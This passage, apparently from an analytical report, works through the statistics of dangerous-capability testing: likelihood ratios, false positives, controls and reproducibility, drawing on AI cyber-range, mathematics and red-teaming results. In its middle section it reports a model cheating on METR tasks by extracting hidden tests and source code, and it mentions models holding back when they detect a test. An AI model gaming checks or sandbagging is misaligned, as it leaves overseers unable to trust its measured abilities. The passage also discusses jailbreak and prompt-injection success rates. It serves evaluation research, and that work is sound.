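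For the existence claim, the alternative is instead that the model can't do the task under any conditions. If that were true, any reported success would have to be a mistake. One reported success can therefore provide far more than one bit of evidence, though how much more depends on how often testers report successes that aren't real.

Kaur considers it invalid to compare the value of a clean sheet on the rate question with the value of a success on the existence question. That comparison can make the success look eighteen times as strong as the clean sheet.

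### When failures do count

Failures are weak evidence only when the test would probably have missed the capability anyway. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that reports success on 90% of models that have the capability and 10% of models that lack it. One failed campaign divides the odds that a model has the capability by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would if a capable model responded dangerously to 1 in 1,000 prompts. One success multiplies the odds by nine, so a success and a failure cancel exactly.

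Suppose the campaign finds the capability only 10% of the time when it exists and has a false-positive rate of 1%. A success multiplies the odds that it exists by ten, but a failure cuts them by only about 9%, so it takes about 24 failures to cancel one success. The asymmetry that Dijkstra and Gwern described applies to tests that usually miss what they are meant to detect.

Testers can learn which kind of test they have by trying it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. AISI produced something close to this in December 2026 with Zero Energy, which it called its hardest cyber range to date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but the two Astra models succeeded. If AISI had tested only Sol,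 it could not have known whether Sol lacked the ability or the network had no way in.

But AISI also tested two newer OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short. So the network did have a way in, and AISI's set-up allowed a capable model to find it. If we treat the two Astra models as positive controls and their runs as independent, 23 successes in 23 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that a model with the ability succeeds in at least 88% of runs. If we also assume that a model without the ability never succeeds, each failure by Sol cuts the odds that it has the same ability by a factor of at least eight.

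The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had the best result in an AISI comparison on an earlier range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Its failures on Zero Energy are therefore evidence that it lacked something specific that the harder network required, rather than hacking skill in general.

A positive control shows that a test works on the control model, but the test may still miss the same ability in another model. The Astra runs show that the test detects the ability in the Astra models, but Sol might have needed a different prompt or a larger budget to show it. Kaur adds that if the target model holds back when it detects signs of a test, a detection rate measured on a model that holds back less will be too high for the target, and the target's failures will be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than they seem. In the hypothetical case,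 nobody has tried any of the six experts' methods on a positive control, so the assessors can't yet say how much the five failures should count.

### Three finishes in ten attempts

The Last Ones, the range on which Sol did so well, is a useful comparison with the hypothetical case because the first model to finish it usually failed. A model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

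The three successes show that the model can finish, even though the seven failures bring its success rate down to about 30%. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten attempts would have a 97% chance of finishing at least once. Many of the failed runs also got far. The model completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. These partial results support the complete ones, since a model that regularly gets past the halfway point could plausibly finish sometimes.

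If Mythos Preview had finished only once, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. With three finishes, it runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower ends matter most for judging whether the danger is negligible. An attacker with ten attempts would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower end for one finish, and about a 50% chance at the lower end for three.

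Repeated success is also less likely to come from scoring mistakes alone. If AISI's scoring wrongly passed one run in 20 at random, a model that couldn't do the task would still have a 40% chance of at least one recorded finish in ten attempts, but only about a 1% chance of three or more.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. These runs are good evidence that both versions can complete the range, but weak evidence that the newer one does so more often. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time, given nine finishes in 20 attempts.

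The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview couldn't do this would have been out of date within weeks, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model. The newer result doesn't prove, however, that the April version could have finished the task with more time or better prompts.

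The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on such a range, since a bigger budget or a human guide might improve the results. It is less clearly true of attacks on real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had no human defenders and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

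The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. The 23 successes were real, but the task was easier than AISI had intended. Repeating a test guards against errors that affect individual runs, but not against a fault that gives every run the same head start.

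## How can a reported success be false, and how far should that discount it?

An honest and careful tester can still report a success that didn't happen. The model may have bypassed the task, given a wrong answer that looked right, or repeated an answer that someone else had already published. Testers may have shown only the best of many results. All of these happened publicly in 2025 and 2026, and in one case the way testers treated false successes changed the measured result by a factor of more than 20.

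### Ways to be fooled

A model can pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed the hidden tests its work would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

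METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes raises the figure to over 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models.

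Even the strict figure may be wrong, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Cheating can also be alarming in itself, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the skills that a cybersecurity threshold is meant to detect. But if the task was meant to measure knowledge of biology, assessors would learn very little about the model's knowledge from it.

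Work can also look finished when the hard part is missing. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, so anyone who checked only that the code ran would have recorded two successes. But the people who wrote the papers graded the results and found that the agents had made no substantial progress on either question.

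Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question one way may undervalue a different approach. Still, few people were better placed to see what was missing. Tests of dangerous capabilities often lack such a judge. Laboratory instructions can look complete but contain one wrong step that only a specialist in that procedure would notice.

Specialists make mistakes too. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that leading experts wrote to test whether AI can produce correct proofs. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After outside experts read the attempts, the company thought at least five were probably correct, but an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises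 proof claim* reports. One known mistake among ten attempts is far too little data to estimate how often such judges err, but it shows that a well-resourced company can be confident in a wrong proof even in a field where people can check every line.

Sometimes a reported answer is correct, but the report is wrong about where it came from. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

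Finding those papers was useful, but it's a different capability from solving the problems, and a patient person with a search engine might have found them too. If someone had already published a solution to the hypothetical stand-in task, that could entirely explain the first expert's success.

The results that reach the public can also be the best of a much larger number. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as "a selection". The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the release included formal proofs, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Selected results aren't necessarily false, but selection makes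 a false one more likely when each attempt has some chance of being wrongly accepted as a success, because more attempts then produce more mistakes to choose from.

### Checking the product

Assessors can settle some of these doubts without getting the model to succeed again. If a model wrote a program, they can run the program as often as they like, even if nobody can get the model to write it a second time. An expert who can't repeat the elicitation may therefore still be able to give assessors the product to check.

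Outsiders can sometimes check a success that they can't repeat, as OpenAI's largest release of mathematics shows. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model that it had not released. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the model to repeat the results. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For those results, mathematicians didn't need access to the model or have to trust the company's judgement of the proof.

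The other results depended on human readers to check them, and readers soon found problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers in less than 24 hours. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, but that counts only what people found on the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

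The lack of a Lean proof isn't a sign that a result is wrong, because formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised before.

A successful check can also cover less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that Lean certifies the proof in the code, which may not be the proof in the paper being checked. Their example is a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user gave ChatGPT this proof and asked for a Lean version, the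 model found the correct factors and returned valid code. The code proved the statement, but the proof the user wanted to check was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One bound stated in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean code needs five and therefore proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Assessors could run into the same trouble if they fix a few bugs to get the hypothetical expert's program to run, because the working version would then be partly their own.

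Checking a product doesn't show how the model produced it either. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating any such claim as unverified until other people could run the model and replicate the results. This advice could apply even to a theorem whose proof he accepted. A mathematician may care most about the theorem, but a capability threshold is about the model, so assessors also need to know that the model did the work rather than the expert. A complete log of the prompts and replies would help a great deal, and assessors could read it without repeating the success.

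Secrecy makes a reported success harder to check. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of modern physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had neither the model nor the proof. This problem would arise far more often with dangerous capabilities than with mathematics, because the best evidence that a model can design something dangerous may be a design that hardly anyone should see. A harmless stand-in task avoids the problem, which is a good reason to choose one whose product other people can test.

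How long it takes to check a reported success depends on the task. If the first expert produced a program, running it on a fresh machine might take an afternoon, far less work than another expert campaign. If the expert produced instructions for a laboratory procedure, a proper check could take weeks of lab work.

### The discount

All these errors enter the calculation through ε, the false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio of one reported success is

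q/ε

where q is the detection rate. For the hypothetical case, take q = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. The ratio is 10, and it raises the assessors' prior odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. That is their view after the first expert's report and before the five failures enter the calculation.

An example with 1,000 new models shows where the 53% comes from. The assessors' prior of 10% means about 100 have the capability and 900 don't. One expert runs one campaign on each model. Of the campaigns on the 100 capable models, 50 report success. Of the campaigns on the other 900, 5%, or 45, report success by mistake. So 50 of the 95 reported successes, or 53%, are on models that have the capability.

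A false-positive rate of 5% doesn't make a reported success 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on how common real successes are. If better checking brought the false-positive rate ε down to 0.5%, there would be only four or five false reports alongside the 50 true ones, and a reported success would be 92% likely to be true.

A figure like 5% could come from five independent ways for a campaign to go wrong: the model exploits the scorer, a judge passes a wrong answer, the answer was already public, the expert gives it away, or the testers are mistaken about which model they are using. If each has a 1% chance of producing a false report, ε is 4.9%. Suppose the assessors check the product thoroughly enough to rule out an exploited scorer and a wrong answer. The other three routes remain, because running a program doesn't show who wrote it, so ε is still about 3% and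 the probability rises only to 65%. To reach 92%, the assessors would have to cut the chance of each of the five to about 0.1%.

If the capability is very hard to bring out, as the first expert's supporters may say, then five failures prove little, but the success is also weaker evidence. Suppose that only one campaign in 50 would find the capability in a model that has it, and that ε is still 5%. A campaign on a capable model can also report a success by mistake, so q is about 7%, made up of the 2% of campaigns that find the capability and 5% of the 98% that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, which raises the probability from 10% to only 13%. Even if the model has the capability, a reported success is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. To avoid this result, the supporters would need evidence that the first expert's method was much better than most, or that ε is tiny.

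Kaur gives a simpler formula for the likelihood ratio, 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the ratio is 20 instead of 10, and the probability is 69%. But Kaur's formula is for a *reproduced* finding, and the hypothetical expert's finding hasn't been reproduced. Using 1/ε assumes that a campaign on a capable model would always produce the finding, whereas at q = 0.5 half of such campaigns would find nothing. Since q can't exceed 1, 1/ε is the highest likelihood ratio that any one reported success could have, however skilled the expert.

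The larger loss is that nothing has ruled out a one-off mistake. If a second, independent campaign also succeeded, the two ratios of 10 would multiply to 100 and the probability would be 92%. The assessors would get the same probability by cutting ε tenfold. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two campaigns' errors are also independent. If both experts used a scorer with the same bug, the second success might add almost no evidence.

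### One campaign, one trial

An expert campaign may contain hundreds of prompts, and it matters a great deal that q and ε describe the whole of it. Suppose the judge in the stand-in task passes only one wrong answer in 1,000. That sounds very strict. But if the expert submits 100 answers, all wrong, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

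With this as ε, the expert's report has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and raises the probability to 37%. Using the judge's error rate for a single answer as the campaign's ε would instead give a ratio of 500 and a probability of 98%. The results differ only because the second calculation combines a detection rate per campaign with an error rate per answer.

Even 9.5% may be too low. The calculation treats the answers as random draws, but a good red-teamer changes approach after each reply, which can lead to flaws in the scoring as well as to real capabilities. If the judge tends to wrongly pass long answers with confident technical vocabulary, an expert who can see which answers came close to passing will drift towards getting answers like that, perhaps without noticing.

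Counting prompts can also make a success look weaker than it is. If the expert succeeds on the hundredth prompt, the 99 earlier failures aren't 99 pieces of evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the expert learned from those replies how to write the hundredth prompt.

For Kaur, an independent trial means running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Experts who share notes between campaigns don't meet that standard, so two of their results count as more than one trial but less than two. Errors can be shared too. In the case of the withdrawn mathematics papers, one wrong sign invalidated three papers, so anyone who had counted them as three independent results had at most one.

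The assessors also need to fix the length of a campaign in advance. If the expert can keep going until an answer passes, ε, the chance of a false success, grows with each answer. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly passing, ε reaches 63% after 1,000 answers. As ε approaches 100%, a success provides almost no evidence of the capability.

### How many campaigns were there?

So far we have assumed that the assessors would have learned the result whether the expert succeeded or failed. Now suppose that 20 teams tested the model independently, and the assessors learn only that at least one reported success. This can happen without any dishonesty if the other teams found nothing and saw no reason to write it up.

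If the model has the capability, the chance of at least one reported success in 20 campaigns is 1 − 0.5^20, which is practically certain. If it lacks the capability, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(1 − 0.5^20)/(1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 1.6

and the probability rises from 10% to only 15%. In the imaginary batch of 1,000 models, nearly all of the 100 capable ones would now have a success to their name, but so would about 577 of the 900 others.

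The same transcript is worth a factor of 10 in one case and 1.6 in the other because the assessors came to see it in different ways. An expert they chose in advance had a 5% chance of giving them a false success. With 20 teams, any of which could have come forward, the chance of at least one false success was 64%. Five teams would still give a fairly useful ratio of 4.3 and a probability of 32%. With 100 teams, the news that somebody succeeded would leave the assessors' probability almost unchanged.

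The assessors would also learn much more from the full count of successes than from knowing that there was at least one. At these rates, a capable model should succeed in about ten of 20 campaigns and an incapable one in about one, so the full count would nearly settle whether the model is capable. This is the practical reason to make testers register campaigns before they start, because assessors who know that there were 20 can ask for the other 19 results. In the hypothetical case, the assessors have six results and can include all of them, but they should still ask the developer whether anyone else tried the task and didn't report it.

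The argument over OpenAI's mathematics is partly about unreported failures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

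Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave a wrong proof for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and that OpenAI's checks passed 1% of the wrong proofs. The release would contain 36 false results. None of these would be theorems with sound Lean proofs, because a computer-checked theorem is true however many other problems the model failed on. For those theorems, the unreported failures affect only the claim about how often the model succeeds. Selection is therefore most damaging when results are hard to check, as they are for many dangerous tasks.

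### Measuring ε

The direct way to measure ε would be to run the procedure on models that certainly lack the capability, which is called a *negative control*. Any success the experts reported would be false, so the share of campaigns with a reported success would be an estimate of ε. The experts shouldn't know which model they have, because if they knew it couldn't do the task, they might give up early or look harder for flaws in an apparent success.

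Small error rates take many campaigns to measure. To be 95% confident that ε is below 5%, the assessors would need to run 59 negative-control campaigns with no false successes. To be equally confident that it is below 0.5%, they would need 598. If each campaign takes three weeks, 598 of them would take one expert more than 34 years of continuous work, and no testing body is likely to pay for that.

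They also need a model that certainly lacks the capability. An old or much smaller model is the safest choice, but it may be too weak to fool anyone. A stronger model that lacks the capability could write more convincing wrong answers and find more bugs in the scorer, so an ε measured on the weak model would be too low. The assessors could instead keep the model used in the real test, so that it is just as persuasive, and change the task. They would give experts a version of the stand-in that has no solution, without telling them so, and see how often someone reports solving it.

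Measuring the parts separately takes less work. A judge who takes ten minutes over each answer could grade 600 answers known to be wrong in 100 hours. If the judge accepted none of them, the assessors could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 0.5% for answers of that kind. The assessors could also search for published solutions and have a software engineer attack the scorer. These tests don't catch everything that can go wrong in a live campaign, where the judge sees the answers that an expert has worked hardest to make convincing. The assessors would also have to convert the judge's error rate per answer into a rate per campaign. Even so, the tests would give a much better estimate of ε than guessing.

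### When nobody knows ε

In practice, hardly anyone will have done this. Kaur concedes that the rate of success on acceptable models is even harder to estimate than the detection rate, because testers must find out how often their procedure reports a success when nothing is wrong. A sceptic might then say that q/ε contains an unknown, and that a probability of 53% is false precision.

The sceptic is right that nobody should quote 53% as a finding. But the formula is useful even without an exact value for ε, because it shows which conclusions different values would support. The table keeps the prior at 10% and q at 0.5.

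| False-positive rate (ε) | Likelihood ratio of one reported success | Probability after one reported success | Probability if all that is known is at least one success in 20 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 92% | 54% |
| 1% | 50 | 85% | 38% |
| 5% | 10 | 53% | 15% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

To think the capability more likely than not after one report, the assessors have to believe that ε is below about 5.6%. To be 90% sure, they have to believe it is below about 0.6%. Two people who disagree about the report can compare their estimates of ε. One may think that a mistaken success of this kind happens in one campaign out of five, and the other in one out of 200, and they can look for evidence about the rate.

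Assessors can often set an upper limit on ε even when they can't estimate it. Kaur recommends using that limit because it avoids overstating the evidence. If they're confident that no more than one campaign in ten would go wrong in this way, a single report has a likelihood ratio of at least 5, which raises the probability to at least 36%. That is far from proof, but it is more than three times the probability they started with, so not knowing the error rate isn't a reason to ignore the report.

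If they think several values of ε are possible, the high ones matter most. Suppose they consider ε equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%. The chance of a false report is then the average, 5.25%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and a probability of 51%. Averaging the two likelihood ratios instead would be wrong. That gives 52.5 and a probability of 85%, as if the chance that the testing was excellent could make up for the chance that it was sloppy.

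The detection rate (q) is also uncertain, but it usually makes less difference. With a false-positive rate (ε) of 5%, raising q from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the probability from 31% to 67%. Lowering ε from 10% to 1% raises it from 36% to 85%. If assessors can test the product, such as a program with a full log of how the model wrote it, a few days of checking might be enough to lower ε that much.

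## What does it show when others cannot repeat the result?

In the hypothetical case, the first expert's report raised the assessors' probability from 10% to 53%. Five other experts then tried the same task and failed. The first success may never have happened, or the others may have been unlucky, used a different model, lacked part of the set-up or been less skilled. The results of further attempts would differ depending on which explanation is right, so assessors can often tell them apart.

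| Explanation | If the first expert tries again | If the others get the original model and a full log |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck at a low success rate | Succeeds now and then | Succeed now and then |
| A changed model | Fails, except on the old version | Succeed |
| Missing logs or settings | Succeeds if the old set-up survives | Succeed |
| Skill the expert can't put into words | Succeeds, even on new tasks | Succeed with the exact prompts but fail on new tasks |
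| An error in the original result | Fails once someone fixes the error | Fail, or make the same mistake |

It's also possible that nobody made a proper attempt, because the developer refused access or trying again was unsafe, in which case there are no failures to explain.

### Bad luck

If the first expert's exact prompt works 5% of the time, the chance that ten reruns all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 reruns, or 299 if the prompt works only 1% of the time. Ten failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%, so they are weak evidence that the result can't be repeated.

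Mathematics provides a harmless example. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed 11 independent attempts by a language model under identical conditions, one of which succeeded. The problem takes seven conceptual steps and the answer is one large whole number, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* appears to describe the same case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved a problem of Naskręcki's that no model had solved before. If the true success rate is 1 in 11, ten more attempts would have a 39% chance of all failing. Those failures would be no reason to doubt the success, because anyone who knows the answer can check the number.

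Repeated failures are evidence of a low success rate if there are enough of them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a check on ten of them that GPT-5 had never solved. The researcher sampled each problem 100 more times, for a total of 132 attempts per problem, and none succeeded. For any one of those problems, that rules out success rates above about 2.2%. The same check on an expert's result would be impractical because it would require 132 expert campaigns.

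Luck is a poor explanation for the five failures in the hypothetical case, because each expert ran a whole campaign of attempts. If all five had found the prompt that works 5% of the time, and each had used it 59 times, the chance that all five would fail is about 3 in 10 million. Someone who attributes the failures to luck must therefore mean either that even a whole campaign rarely succeeds, which also weakens the first expert's report, or that the others never found the right prompt, which is a claim about their skill or missing records rather than luck.

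### The same prompt, a different answer

Users often can't remove the randomness that makes luck matter. The usual control is *temperature*, a setting that determines how often the software picks a less probable token. At zero it should always pick the most probable one. But GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that even when researchers repeated the same prompts at temperature zero, about 24% of the outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were distinct. With small changes to the prompts, the figure was 57%. An expert who reconstructs a prompt from memory may therefore get an answer that differs from the original transcript.

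Developers could make their tests more repeatable. In the Thinking Machines Lab test with 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, the answers first diverged over his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then changed the software so that the number of other requests no longer affected the arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers matched. The change slows the software down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer that ran its dangerous-capability tests this way, and recorded any random choices, could let assessors regenerate a disputed transcript word for word. It would have to do both from the start, because switching the software afterwards wouldn't recover the original answer.

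Different wording doesn't always mean a different result. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* describes three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 requirements, each with a success rate close to 96%. Rounding differences caused by hardware are also small. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they matter mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. They're therefore unlikely to make a model complete a task that is otherwise almost impossible for it. They can matter more when no token is close to certain. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

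Sometimes a result fails to repeat because the scoring varies. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, with another AI model judging whether each answer was harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they switched off the randomness in the judge. An assessor who hears that a success won't repeat should have someone score the original answer again, which may take minutes and doesn't require access to the tested model.

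### A different model, or half a record

A hosted model can also change without its users noticing. *PromptResponse* cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of nominally the same GPT-4 model changed over time.

Whether others can repeat a result can depend heavily on the model version. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of whether malicious web content could hijack its models while they used a browser. The attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% on its successor, Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, five independent attempts would all fail about 3% of the time on the older model and 94% of the time on the newer one. Five failures on Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be almost no evidence about whether an earlier success on Sonnet 4.5 was real. They would be relevant to whether the current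 model is dangerous, which a regulator may care about more.

Testing the original version isn't always possible. Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of several published attacks, but Anthropic withdrew it before the paper was ready. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply and did not test them.

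Vaccaro and colleagues observed that red-team exercises tend to end once harmful content appears, so the first expert may never have tried for a second success. If so, the lack of one is not evidence of anything.

### How good were the other five?

Suppose the assessors have ruled out these problems. All six experts had the same model, tools and time, and the scoring kept the false-positive rate ε at 5%. The weight of the five failures then depends on q, the other experts' detection rate.

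If the five people who failed were as good as the first expert, q is 0.5 for each of them. Each failure then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95, and all five together multiply them by 0.04. Odds of 10 to 9 become about 0.045 to 1, a probability of 4%, which would be lower than the assessors' estimate before anyone tested the model.

If q is only 0.06 for the other five, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.95, so all five failures together lower the probability only from 53% to 51%.

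| Detection rate (q) of the other five | What their five failures multiply the odds by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 4% |

Taken together, the six campaigns are evidence for the capability if the detection rate is below about 0.4 and evidence against it if the rate is higher. The first expert's supporters and the sceptics can therefore agree about the transcript, the prior and the error rate and still reach probabilities of 51% and 4%, solely because they disagree about how likely the other five people were to find the capability if it exists.

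The top row assumes that the first expert is much better than the others. If that expert's detection rate were also 0.06, the final probability would be only 11%. The row also assumes that the assessors had good reason to think the first expert was better before the tests. If they knew only that one of the six had the rare skill, with a q of 0.5 against 0.06 for the rest, a success wouldn't prove which expert had it, because each of the six had a chance of reporting a success by mistake. Allowing for this lowers the probability from 51% to 19%. To use the top row, the supporters need evidence of the first expert's skill that doesn't come from the disputed success, such as a record of finding things on other models that other people later confirmed.

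### Do testers differ that much?

A q of 0.06 is barely above the 5% rate at which people report success by mistake. Once those mistakes are removed, the top row of the table implies that the first expert really finds the capability about 47% of the time and the others about 1% of the time. That is roughly a 45-fold difference between people the assessors presumably all chose for their skill.

Nobody seems to have measured such a difference for dangerous capabilities, but there is evidence about smaller ones. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that testers' instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker. This produced 22,500 attacks on five models,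 of which 20,812 gave usable results.

Instructions that included worked examples led to success in 21.7% of attacks, compared with 14.4% for instructions without them. Defining what counts as harm lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

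Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems too strong for differences of this size, though it's a good reason to publish the instructions. The study had no human testers, and the effects of examples and definitions may partly reflect other differences between the five original texts. Still, it found that different instructions can make the same tester about one and a half times as successful, which matters for the hypothetical case. If the first expert had better instructions than the other five, their failures should count for somewhat less, but it would take a much larger effect to get from 47% to 1%.

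Results from human testers are harder to interpret. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to make models disobey instructions that should have taken priority. Against GPT-5-Mini, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but in only 1.5% of attempts, averaging about 33 attempts per task. If every attempt had the same independent 1.5% chance, 33 attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time. Persistence alone could therefore produce figures like these, and we can't tell from the totals whether a few gifted testers achieved most of the successes. A breakdown by tester would show this, and anyone who runs a large red-teaming exercise could publish one.

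The widest gaps in performance may be between methods. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker substantially outperformed human red-teamers on the same set of tasks, but that it isn't better at everything. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods find effective but unnatural-looking inputs that human red-teamers often miss. If the first expert used a method that the other five didn't know about, a 45-fold difference becomes easier to believe. But the expert can write down the method, and the others could then try it.

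### What happened when researchers tried again

Two papers from 2026 measured how often published or recorded results could be reproduced. Their findings look contradictory, because most results were reproduced in one paper and none were in the other.

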